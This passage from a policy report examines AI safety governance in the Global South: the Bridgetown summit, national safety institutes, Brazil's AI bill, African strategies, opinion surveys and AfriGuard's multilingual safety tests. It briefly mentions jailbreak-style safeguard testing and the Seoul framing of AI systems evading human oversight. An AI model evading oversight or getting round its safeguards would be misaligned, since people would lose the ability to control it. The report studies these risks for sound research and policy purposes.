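Bargaining power is the harder problem. Indonesia could attach conditions when it restored access to Grok, but it has about a thousand times as many people as Barbados. A company might rather lose its Barbadian customers than rewrite its contracts for them. The demand would be more realistic if the Caribbean states made it together, or if a large market adopted Macron's idea of conditions for entry and made the demand one of them.

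These are the most concrete demands that any Global South leader made of frontier companies that autumn, and neither requires a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. Mottley took seriously the possibility of an AI agent attacking a bank and asked who would pay for it. She approached the danger as a customer who has to live with the product, as does nearly every government in the Global South.

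### The framework, the computing pools and the fund

Guterres closed the summit by asking governments to work on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, with support so that every country could apply them. Gill said "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems.

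In his opening speech Guterres had asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026). The assessments and lessons depend on the common terminology. If one country used "serious incident" to mean a patient's death and another used it to mean a leaked password, their reports could not be usefully combined. Gill added that insurance could cover risks that remained after every precaution, and that countries should plan on the assumption that some would materialise.

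Accounts of the deadline differ. UN News reported that Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions". Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* carries an AFP quotation in which he asked them to develop the framework over the next year, and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gave the same target. A year is short for the UN, which took almost that long to turn its 2024 promise of a scientific panel into a resolution. Guterres's term ends in December, before the year is up, and he said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to controlling AI.

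Participants also proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies pay for regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, so that each country could count on a basic amount of computing power. Sharing makes sense for small states such as Barbados, Belize and Grenada, which could hardly keep a cluster of their own busy. They could divide the hours on one cluster and use some of them to check models before buying. They would still have to agree on who hosts it, who pays for the electricity and who gets to use it first after a hurricane.

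Funding is the weakest part. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the summit's closing text names no donors, according to the Berliner Zeitung. He asked for the same sum in New Delhi nine months earlier. It would be a modest start, since one estimate puts the cost of the data centres Africa alone needs by 2030 at three times that.

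The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. It is a political appeal by the hosts and commits nobody to pay. The Berliner Zeitung found it unclear which states would formally join and saw no evidence of support from Washington or Beijing. Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, which sounds like the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

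Companies also had reasons to like this mixture. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", and that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. He may well be right on both points, but governments should bear in mind that only the second would bring revenue to Microsoft, which sells the cloud services that would carry much of that spread.

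### Whether access is a condition

The Global South governments that signed the Call for Control accepted the claim that frontier models are dangerous enough to need outside control. They signed after real incidents, while Washington was mocking the idea. The Call for Control does not make its demands conditional on access. Kenya and South Africa accepted mandatory testing in it. It also says that oversight must not widen the gap, but it has no provision for them to withdraw their support if the gap grows.

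Six Global South states signed at launch. Even if all twelve later signatories were also from the Global South, the total would be 18, compared with the 43 that endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February. Part of the difference is organisational, because India had a summit, months of preparation and a large diplomatic service to collect names. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many governments would rather endorse a text about access than one about danger.

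The word "control" also helped the two sides to agree, because they could use it to mean different things. The Nordic text is about people keeping control of AI systems. In Bridgetown, Guterres spoke of power passing from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and Mottley spoke of reining in the concentration of power. Independent testing and incident reports serve both aims. The two sides would disagree over a rule that made models safer but left the same five companies in charge, which might satisfy the Nordic side but not the Bridgetown side.

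In one sense, access is a practical condition for carrying out an agreement, apart from any bargaining. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited. A government without such a team cannot act on a warning overnight, even if it signed in good faith. The Kenyan outlet Radio Generation quoted Guterres as saying in his opening speech that "safety must travel with the technology" (*UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*). For low-income countries, that means someone has to pay for engineers as well as chatbots.

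So the fund will be better evidence than further signatures of whether rich states take the access clauses seriously. Gill listed three meetings in 2027 where governments could act on the Bridgetown ideas: the UN dialogue in New York in May, the Geneva summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December.

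## Whether signatory states built safety institutions at home

Twelve Global South states, counting Singapore, signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement or both. In December 2026, only India and Singapore were known to have a named AI safety institute, and only Singapore and Kenya belonged to the international network of such bodies. The signatories had not promised to found institutes. At Bletchley they agreed to build risk-based national policies and to collaborate "as appropriate", and the Seoul statement referred to safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". Still, a staffed and funded body is the strongest sign that a government takes the subject seriously, because it costs money every year.

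### The same questions for each signatory

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

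In the table, "none known" is weaker than "none", because a small unit inside a ministry can work for years without a website.

| State | Named safety body | Legal footing for AI policy | Staff and budget | Published test of a model | In the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | None known | Bill awaiting a vote in the lower house | None known | None known | No |
| Chile | None known | Bill in Congress | None known | None known | No |
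| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025 | Government programme, no statute | No separate figures known | None known | No |
| Indonesia | None known | Ethics circular of 2023, without penalties | None known | None known | No |
| Kenya | None known; the president's technology envoy represented it at the network's launch | Data protection law, no AI law | None known | Took part in a joint test | Yes |
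| Mexico | None known | Draft bill of 2024 | None known | None known | No |
| Nigeria | None known | Four merged bills, at second reading in December 2024 | None known | None known | No |
| Philippines | None known | No general AI law known | None known | None known | No |
| Rwanda | None known | National AI policy of 2023 | About $76.5 million for the whole policy | None known | No |
| Saudi Arabia | None known; it has a general data and AI authority | Royal decree of 2019 | None known for safety | None known | No |
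| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at a university | Government designation of 2024 | S$50 million for the host centre | Yes, with partners | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | None known; it has a minister for AI | Cabinet post created in 2017 | None known for safety | None known | No |

Singapore is the only state with an entry in every column of the table. It is one of the world's richest countries, and it belonged to the smaller group that discussed model testing at Bletchley and Seoul. It saved time by making an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its safety institute.

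### India's AI Safety Institute

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, announced India's AI safety institute at the end of January 2025. At the same event he said that more than 18,000 graphics processors were available for AI work, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). In December 2024, the government had told parliament's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2024), that it had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies about the institute's scope. The government wanted the institute to be a "key pillar" of AI governance.

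No law establishes the institute. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the Cabinet approved in March 2024. According to the government's Press Information Bureau, a division of the IT ministry runs the mission. Ministers could therefore set up the institute without waiting for parliament, and a later minister could close it the same way.

It has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central office assigns projects to universities, research institutes and companies. For example, if the ministry wanted to know whether a popular chatbot would explain how to make a nerve agent when asked in Tamil, the hub could assign the project to a university with chemists and Tamil-speaking engineers, who would write the questions, run the test and report back.

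This arrangement lets India use expertise it already has without paying for a new laboratory. But a project team breaks up when its funding runs out, and a developer is less likely to give an unreleased model to a changing set of professors than to a permanent office with vetted staff. Companies can also join as partners, so the hub would need a way to stop them from assessing their own products or their rivals'.

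The mission has a total budget of 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion. In 2024 the government allocated about 0.2% of this, 20.46 crore (roughly $2.5 million) over five years, to the "safe and trusted" part of the mission, which includes the institute. Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its own institute.

The mission as a whole has also spent slowly. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) puts spending in the financial year 2024–25 at ₹19 crore. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the next year, cut that to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the mission spends both years' money in full, it will have used under a fifth of its outlay in three of its five years. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* reports that computing power takes more than 40% of the spending and that money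 for governance frameworks remains limited.

The projects the government described to parliament in December 2024 included explainable AI, governance testing and tools for auditing algorithms. These are useful for checking loan software, but testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack is a different task. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that the institute was working to build safety, security and trust, and that tools and frameworks were still in development.

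India was not a founding member of the network and had still not joined in 2026. It had no institute in November 2024, but that need not have kept it out, because Kenya joined without a known institute. India may prefer groups it leads, such as the Global South network of research institutions launched at its summit in New Delhi.

### Kenya's network membership and its national strategy

Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented Kenya at the San Francisco meeting. Kenya was the only African country to join the network there, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. NIST, the American standards agency, describes the network's members as government bodies in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, but Thigo is not known to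 represent a Kenyan institute.

Thigo said the network would help members share knowledge and avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation" (KBC, *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*). The network's first subjects were synthetic content, testing foundation models (the large models on which developers build products) and assessing the risks of advanced systems. The last two are close to the frontier-safety agenda.

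Membership has produced at least one result that Kenya would have struggled to produce alone. In 2025 its representatives joined a joint exercise led by Singapore's institute, in which members tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The tests covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. The contribution is modest, but it addresses the complaint that safety institutes do not test in the languages Africans speak.

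In March 2025 Kenya launched an AI strategy that runs to 2030. Its three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, and governance is a supporting theme alongside talent, investment and ethics. The International Science Council (2026) reports that the government's main aim is to turn Kenya from a consumer of AI into a net exporter, and that Kenya has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019. That law can protect people whose data a company misuses, but it does not require anyone to check whether a model is dangerous.

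Foreign grants and multinational companies pay for most AI research in Kenya, according to the International Science Council. If the government founded a safety institute, its testers might come from university departments that depend on the companies whose models they would test. Foreign support tends to follow the donor's priorities. A forum that Kenya and Italy held in Nairobi in February 2026 offered computing power to 130 innovators across Africa for work on climate, food security and voice technology in local languages, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026).

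In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya, a private body, drafted a bill to establish a professional society that would have licensed work on robotics and AI. Okolo and Raji report criticism that the bill was too narrow and lacked effective means of enforcement.

In September 2026 Kenya was still working towards an AI policy. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) describes a meeting at Daystar University where officials and researchers heard the findings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Less than two weeks later, President Ruto signed the Finnish and Norwegian call to control frontier AI. His government is following the subject but has not yet given any domestic office responsibility for it.

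### Nigeria's strategy and pending bills

Nigeria's draft AI strategy, which Bosun Tijani's ministry published in August 2024, has five pillars: infrastructure, a strong AI sector, adoption across the economy, responsible development, and governance. A safety body could fit under the last two. Nigeria has had a national centre for AI and robotics since 2020, and the government could add a small testing unit there more cheaply than it could found an institute, but it is not known to have done so.

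One of the four merged AI bills in Nigeria's House of Representatives would create a national institute for AI and robotic studies. Okolo and Raji examine another, the Control of Usage of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Nigeria Bill, which would require AI systems to respect human rights, privacy and fairness. It would also make developers and users accountable for the consequences and introduce risk assessments and penalties.

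They mainly criticize the bill for not sorting risks into levels and for lacking technical specifications. A company running a spam filter would therefore face the same general principles as one releasing a model that could help with a cyberattack, and a regulator would have no legal reason to look at the model first. The bill's safety language is broad enough to cover a frontier model, but its drafters seem to have had everyday software in mind.

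### Brazil's AI bill

Of the four cases, Brazil has written the most detailed provisions on general-purpose models, though it did not sign the Seoul statement. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Bill 2338 in May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed nearly 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The bill sorts AI systems by their effects on people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets stricter rules for riskier ones.

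A committee version of the AI bill published by Brazil's Senate defines a general-purpose system as one trained on large-scale data that can do many different tasks, including some its developers did not plan. Developers have extra duties if their general-purpose systems carry "systemic risk". The text the Senate later passed defines this as potential harm with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights.

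The European Union's AI Act uses the same term but ties it to a model's capabilities, which it presumes are high once training has used a certain amount of computing power. The Brazilian definition has no such threshold. A model that helped someone make a virus would probably qualify, since the right to life is a fundamental right, but a regulator would have to argue the case from the model's effects on people, which is harder before anyone has been hurt.

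Several senators proposed amendments to limit the duties on general-purpose models to models classed as high-risk. Eduardo Gomes, who steered the bill through the Senate, rejected this because the text already applied only to models with systemic risk (Gomes, in *Complementação de voto*). The amendments could have exempted most frontier models, because the bill assigns high risk largely according to what a system is for, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Gomes also records a duty on developers to provide technical documentation and clear instructions, so that the firms using a model understand how it works.

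He made other concessions. He had previously weakened protections for workers at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, according to Data Privacy Brasil. Later, at the opposition's request, he removed Article 31, which placed a duty on developers before commercial release, Brasil de Fato reported. He said the article concerned identifying foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information. It was one of the bill's closest equivalents to the pre-release checks that frontier-safety advocates want.

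Brazil's AI bill would set up a national system of regulators rather than a safety institute. The existing data protection authority would coordinate these regulators, who would oversee high-risk AI systems and study how to keep the law up to date (Correio Braziliense, 2025). This is quicker than building a new body, although lawyers who handle privacy complaints would have to hire people who can test models. The government has since proposed a companion bill to create the system, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026).

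Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has now had the AI bill for two years. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve public hearings by the Chamber's special committee between May and September 2025. In May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he expected the committee's report on 9 June (TNOnline, *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*). That day he postponed the vote because deputies were still drafting the text and needed an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). Companies still had to follow the electoral court's rules on AI in campaigns.

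Deputies disagree with parts of the Senate's text, and the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, has looked for a compromise that would not have to return to the Senate (Diário do Nordeste, *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso*). *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro* (Diniz and Redondo, 2026) describes a rival bill from February 2026 as focusing on sectors where a mistake can take lives or deprive people of rights or essential services. A law limited to particular sectors could easily leave out general-purpose models.

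In November, after the summer's incidents, Ribeiro mentioned that the heads of large AI companies were worried about "the risk of loss of control", according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). He will write the version of the bill that deputies vote on. The bill deals more with rights than with loss of control.

The proposals were still pending on 2 December, according to Correio Braziliense's *Cibersegurança deve ser a prioridade máxima no Congresso, diz especialista* (2026). The Chamber planned to vote the next day on a different bill, about competition among large technology platforms, but party leaders thought even that vote could be delayed until 2027 (Folha de Pernambuco's *Câmara tenta votar regulação econômica das big techs nesta quinta-feira (3)*).

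If the AI bill passes, Brazil will have more power to enforce it than most signatories would have with a similar law, because companies would be reluctant to leave such a large market. According to OpenAI figures cited by Diniz and Redondo, Brazil is the third-largest user of ChatGPT, and Brazilians send it about 215 million messages a day.

### Chile, Rwanda and the Gulf states

**Chile** has a bill that sorts AI risks into four levels, from unacceptable to none, and would apply to any AI system operating in the country, even one deployed from abroad, according to Okolo and Raji. Chile had already chosen a regional approach before it went to Bletchley. In October 2023 it hosted a ministerial summit in Santiago, where Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed a declaration on AI ethics that follows UNESCO's principles. The summit also produced a Chilean-led working group, which proposed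 an intergovernmental AI council for the region.

**Rwanda** had a funded AI policy before the Bletchley summit. Okolo and Raji describe its approach as decolonial, meaning that it tries to reduce the Global North's influence on how Africa governs AI. The country's best-known AI institution is C4IR Rwanda, the technology policy centre that organised the Kigali summit. The centre advises the government and arranges partnerships rather than testing models.

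**Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates** are not known to have safety institutes, though cost is a weaker excuse for them than for any other signatory. Both could easily afford an institute several times the size of India's, and both are investing heavily in data centres and their own models. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and Saudi Arabia created its data and AI authority in 2019. The absence is more noticeable in the Emirates, which signed the call to control frontier AI in September 2026.

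### Whether signing caused any of it

Most of these institutions and laws began before the first summit in November 2023, so signing the Bletchley Declaration cannot have caused them. The earlier ones are the Gulf bodies, Nigeria's AI centre, Rwanda's policy and the Brazilian and Chilean bills. India's and Singapore's institutes, Kenya's network membership and the Kenyan and Nigerian strategies came afterwards.

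India announced its institute 14 months after Bletchley and less than two weeks before the Paris summit, which it co-chaired. The government told parliament that it wanted guardrails to make AI safe and trusted. As co-chair, India also had an obvious reason to want an institute to talk about. The summit series probably influenced India, though more through co-chairing a summit than through signing the Bletchley Declaration.

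Kenya is better evidence of the summits' influence. The network grew out of an agreement at Seoul among the smaller group that had discussed model testing, and Kenya was the only founding member from outside that group. Kenya's ministers had attended both summits, which made it an easier choice than a country that had attended neither. Relations with Washington may have helped too, because the United States convened the network's first meeting and had named Kenya a major non-NATO ally a few months earlier.

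Strategies allow a wider comparison. Okolo and Raji list 13 African countries that had an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. The list includes all three African signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, compared with ten of the other 52 members of the African Union. This is weak evidence that signing had an effect, because Britain chose whom to invite. Rwanda already had a policy. Kenya and Nigeria, which have two of Africa's largest technology sectors, would probably have written strategies anyway, as Egypt, Ghana and Senegal did without going to Bletchley.

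Foreign funding could have helped the summits lead to institutions at home. Britain's development programme included laboratories at African universities, but they worked on responsible AI in general, and no safety institute is known to have resulted from it.

Some developing states have also passed general AI laws without joining the Bletchley process, while some governments that joined it have not. Vietnam had attended neither summit when it passed its law in December 2025, and Kazakhstan's president had signed one a month earlier. These laws are evidence of regulation more than of frontier model testing.

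### Money, staff and politics

The World Bank counts six incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks and other breaches, in low-income countries and 500 in high-income ones. It classes about 25 countries as low-income, so about three quarters of them have no team even if each of the six is in a different country. A government with no team to respond when a bank is hacked has little use for a laboratory that tests AI models, and would be right to build the response team first.

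The figure is less useful for explaining the signatories' record, because in 2025 Rwanda was the only one of the twelve in the low-income group. India and Brazil have large technical workforces, and the Gulf states can hire technical staff. The figure better describes the problem in Togo or Sierra Leone, where governments have shown interest in the subject but signed neither of the first two summit texts.

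Between these extremes, shortages of people and infrastructure matter. Okolo and Raji report that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide, and that many universities in the Global Majority lack specialised staff and advanced computers. Companies from rich countries also hire away qualified engineers. A Kenyan institute would compete for the same few people with banks and start-ups in Nairobi and with employers abroad.

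Low priority has held India back more than lack of money. It planned to provide 10,000 GPUs and has reached 38,000, so the state can build quickly when it wants to, but it gave safety a tiny share of the same programme. Brazil's Senate has passed a bill and the country has an authority ready to take charge, but the process is stuck on a political disagreement between deputies and senators over the text.

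An institute also needs access to models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a small team in Lagos could start testing one immediately. To test a closed model, especially before release, the team would need the developer's cooperation, and companies have mostly given that kind of access to the British and American institutes. Global Issues quotes the UN envoy's warning that the risk "can travel anywhere" while the capacity to deal with it cannot.

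### Empty signatures, or too early to tell

The argument that the signatures were empty rests mainly on the richer signatories. Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates all had the means to do more in three years. None is known to have published a test of a frontier model, and only India founded a body with safety in its name. A government seriously worried about AI-assisted attacks would at least have wanted its own people to examine the models its citizens use.

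Three years is a short time to pass an AI law. The European Union, with far more staff, took more than three years to turn its AI proposal into a law in force, and Brazil's bill is only a few months behind that pace. Lack of time is a weaker defence for not having a safety institute, because an institute needs no act of parliament. Britain announced its institute the week before the Bletchley summit and launched it there, and India announced its own just over a year later.

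Others argue that shared bodies suit smaller states better than twelve separate institutes. A regional laboratory could pay a few good engineers properly and test AI systems in languages that cross borders, as Kiswahili does in East Africa. Companies would also find it harder to ignore than one small country. Universities have started to organise this way. Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology became a founding member of a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building in July 2026 (JKUAT (2026)). The network is for training and support, so it would help produce testers but would not do the testing.

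So far, the regional bodies are no further along than the national ones, so most of the work that governments leave to them is not yet being done. The ASEAN AI Safety Network was still awaiting formal establishment in July 2026. The Africa AI Council has no known safety task force, and the Latin American council began as a proposal at the Santiago summit.

A shared laboratory would also need national authorities to act on its findings. If it found that a chatbot gave advice on making explosives when asked in Kiswahili, only the Kenyan government could order the company to fix the fault or stop offering the service in Kenya. Kenya would need a law allowing this and an official to enforce it, both of which cost much less than a laboratory. Sharing a laboratory while enforcing nationally seems reasonable for the poorer signatories, and the capacity-building fund that Guterres has proposed would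 be an obvious way to pay for the laboratory. India, Brazil and the Gulf states could afford their own laboratories as well as enforcement.

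## Evidence on whether frontier-safety norms have local support

A government can sign a text on frontier risk even if few people in the country share the concern. Evidence on local support comes from government strategies and speeches, opinion surveys, proposals by local researchers and tests of AI models in local languages. Most of it is about Africa, where officials and researchers worry widely about AI's harms, but it is mainly researchers who argue for preventing a catastrophe.

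### What African strategies and speeches emphasise

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 13 national AI strategies and policy frameworks, the African Union's strategy, and 35 speeches, press releases and other statements by ten governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. They scored each document by hand because there were too few for reliable computer analysis. They judged each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about carrying out and monitoring its plans.

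All 14 strategies scored high on development. Their safety scores varied much more.

| Attention to safety | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

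The safety score covers ethics, regulation and risk management of every kind, so a high score does not mean that a government worries about frontier models. When governments discussed risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. They wrote little about the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of increasingly capable systems. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments emphasize opportunity and give safety too little weight.

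The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is strong. The second half depends on how much attention to safety is enough, and the study has no comparison group outside Africa. It acknowledges that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first, and eight of the 14 strategies scored medium or better.

The study's categories also make it a rough guide to views on catastrophic risk. Iluobe and Selvan divide safety into near-term problems, such as disinformation and cybercrime, and longer-term "structural" ones, such as concentrated power and AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. A biological attack planned with a chatbot's help fits neither group well. A government preparing for AI-assisted attacks on its power grid would probably get credit only for near-term safety.

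Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the three African governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration, all have strategies that scored medium to high or better. But so do Ethiopia, Ghana and Morocco, which were not at Bletchley, and Rwanda adopted its policy before the summit.

Documents can overstate or understate a government's concern about AI safety. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to be aspirational and may exceed what a government can carry out. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its speeches scored low, and Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026 that his country's "slumber" worried him more than AI. The collection of speeches leaves out occasions where AI was a side topic, such as a speech on interest rates in which a central bank governor warns about AI-assisted fraud. It also omits some texts in languages the researchers could not use, and any unpublished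 work by security agencies.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) reports that the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, which covers activity as well as stated commitments, found evidence of work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 11 of 41 African countries (26.8%). A country could qualify through the work of a university or charity even if its government had done nothing. Data collection ended in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, so the figure is a baseline and cannot show how governments responded to the summits.

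Poverty may help explain why governments prioritize near-term AI harms, but Iluobe and Selvan point out that these harms also fit existing laws and have identifiable victims, some of whom are politicians. A minister who has appeared in a deepfake already knows that deepfakes are dangerous. The loss of human control over AI has no identifiable victims yet, and no ministry is obviously responsible for it. Rules against deepfakes and fraud would therefore easily fit local priorities in most of these countries, while someone would need to explain how rules on frontier models relate to those priorities.

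### What the public thinks

Legitimacy also depends on the public. The best evidence on public opinion is a Pew Research Center survey of adults in 25 countries in early 2025, which included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, the five large states that have featured most in the debate. In those five countries interviewers met people face to face, so the samples include people who are not online.

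Pew asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were more concerned and 16% more excited. About half of Brazilians were more concerned, which was among the highest shares and roughly the same as in the United States. However, only 12% of adults in Kenya and 14% in India had heard or read a lot about AI, and answers from people who have barely heard of it are weak evidence of support for any particular rule.

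In India, 89% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, as did 74% in Indonesia. Across the 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to do so and 27% trusted China. People may therefore accept a safety rule more readily from their own government than from the United States or China, which build most frontier models. This is a practical reason to involve local officials in writing the rules.

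Online polls call for more caution. The polling company Ipsos runs a yearly survey that covers Brazil, India and Indonesia but not Kenya or Nigeria. In 2024, 80% of its Indonesian respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its samples in Brazil, India and Indonesia are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. People in these groups probably have better reasons for optimism about AI than, for example, farm workers, so the 80% figure may overstate optimism among Indonesians as a whole.

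Neither poll's question mentions engineered viruses or AI escaping human control, so Brazilians who said they were "more concerned than excited" may have been thinking of their jobs, their children's schoolwork or voice-cloning scams.

### Safety agendas written by African researchers

The fullest proposal from the continent is *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by 25 researchers and practitioners. Segun and colleagues define AI safety broadly enough to include existential risks, and they take their three categories of risk from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. They do not rank the risks, but they fill the categories with African cases:

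- **Malicious use:** surveillance of opponents, manipulated elections, foreign influence, armed groups, cybercrime, and abuse of women and girls.
- **Malfunction:** unreliable systems, and bias in models trained mostly on Western data.
- **Systemic risks:** lost jobs, and the burden of energy use, water use and electronic waste.

In several cases involving general-purpose models, the frontier and local agendas cover the same danger. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. Segun and colleagues also warn that AI programming tools could find weaknesses in poorly defended government websites.

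At Seoul, ministers used "loss of control" to mean AI systems that evade human oversight. Segun and colleagues use the phrase differently. They put it in a heading about military AI, and the cases beneath it are extremists who raid army bases and might seize AI-enabled weapons, private military contractors who use AI without oversight, and terrorist groups that make propaganda with open-source tools. In these cases, people lose control of the technology to other people. This makes the term useful to a defence ministry in the Sahel, but it leaves out the scenario that worried ministers at Seoul. The paper does not discuss biological weapons either.

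The authors propose five measures:

1. Governments should base AI safety policy on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to harm.
2. An African AI safety institute should test locally developed models, study risks in the region, and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach people about AI and its risks.
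4. An early warning system should detect deepfakes and disinformation campaigns, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
5. The African Union should hold an annual forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

The forum has the strongest evidence of government support, because the African Union's strategy already calls for an annual conference on the subject. The strategy also recommends that governments write rules for the safety challenges of "advanced and complex" AI systems, which is the closest it comes to addressing frontier risk. The forum would also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all the Union's 55 members, which would give more weight to demands such as Barbados's emergency switch.

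The proposed institute would give African governments their own evidence about frontier models, but the plan includes no cost estimate or funding source. A month later, Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) noted that the continent still had no dedicated centre, despite repeated calls for one.

Wiaterek and colleagues come closer to the frontier agenda in their brief on regional capacity. They discuss armed conflict, economic hardship and AI avatars that spread disinformation in Burkina Faso, then warn that advanced AI could cause mass devastation, or even human extinction, long before its promised benefits arrive. Their strongest argument is that African officials need to take part in safety talks to get warnings, because the countries that test models will not volunteer everything they learn. This gives a government a reason to join even if it thinks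 extinction very unlikely.

Philip Thigo, who represents Kenya in the international testing network, puts dependence first. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he told a roundtable in February 2026 that bad outcomes for Africa included AI systems that create dependency instead of capacity, and that take African data while the value accumulates elsewhere. At the same event, Jonathan Shock, who co-wrote the African agenda, pointed to disinformation around elections. Both men work closely with the international safety community, but neither began with the catastrophic cases in the summit texts.

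### Testing safeguards in local languages

Tests in local languages appeal to both frontier developers and health ministries because one set of tests can check what each wants. Developers want their models to refuse dangerous requests in any language, and a health ministry wants the same models to answer a mother's question about malaria correctly in Hausa.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supported this work from outside the summits with its warning that safeguards are falling behind and its example of mistranslated antibiotics. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American developers, also treats language as part of catastrophic risk. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) says that safety training can weaken outside English, especially in languages with little digital text.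 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

The most detailed African measurements are from Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, a set of tests in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yorùbá and isiZulu. They built it in four steps:

1. They drew up ten categories of harm from an existing safety benchmark, companies' usage policies, the African agenda described above and talks with two specialists in African AI governance.
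2. An AI model wrote scenarios set in each country, and three native speakers judged whether each was realistic and true to local life.
3. For each scenario, the model wrote two harmless requests and two harmful ones. Native speakers labelled them.
4. Software translated the requests, and native speakers corrected the results.

Pairing the requests matters because a model that refused everything would look safe but be useless. In a scenario about a farming village, for instance, a good model would help a person who asks how to store pesticide safely and refuse one who asks how to harm a neighbour with it.

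The next table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the ten models whose answers were graded. The safety score measures how well a model handled the risk in each request.

| Model | Type | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 |
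| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | Open-weight, adapted for African languages | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 |
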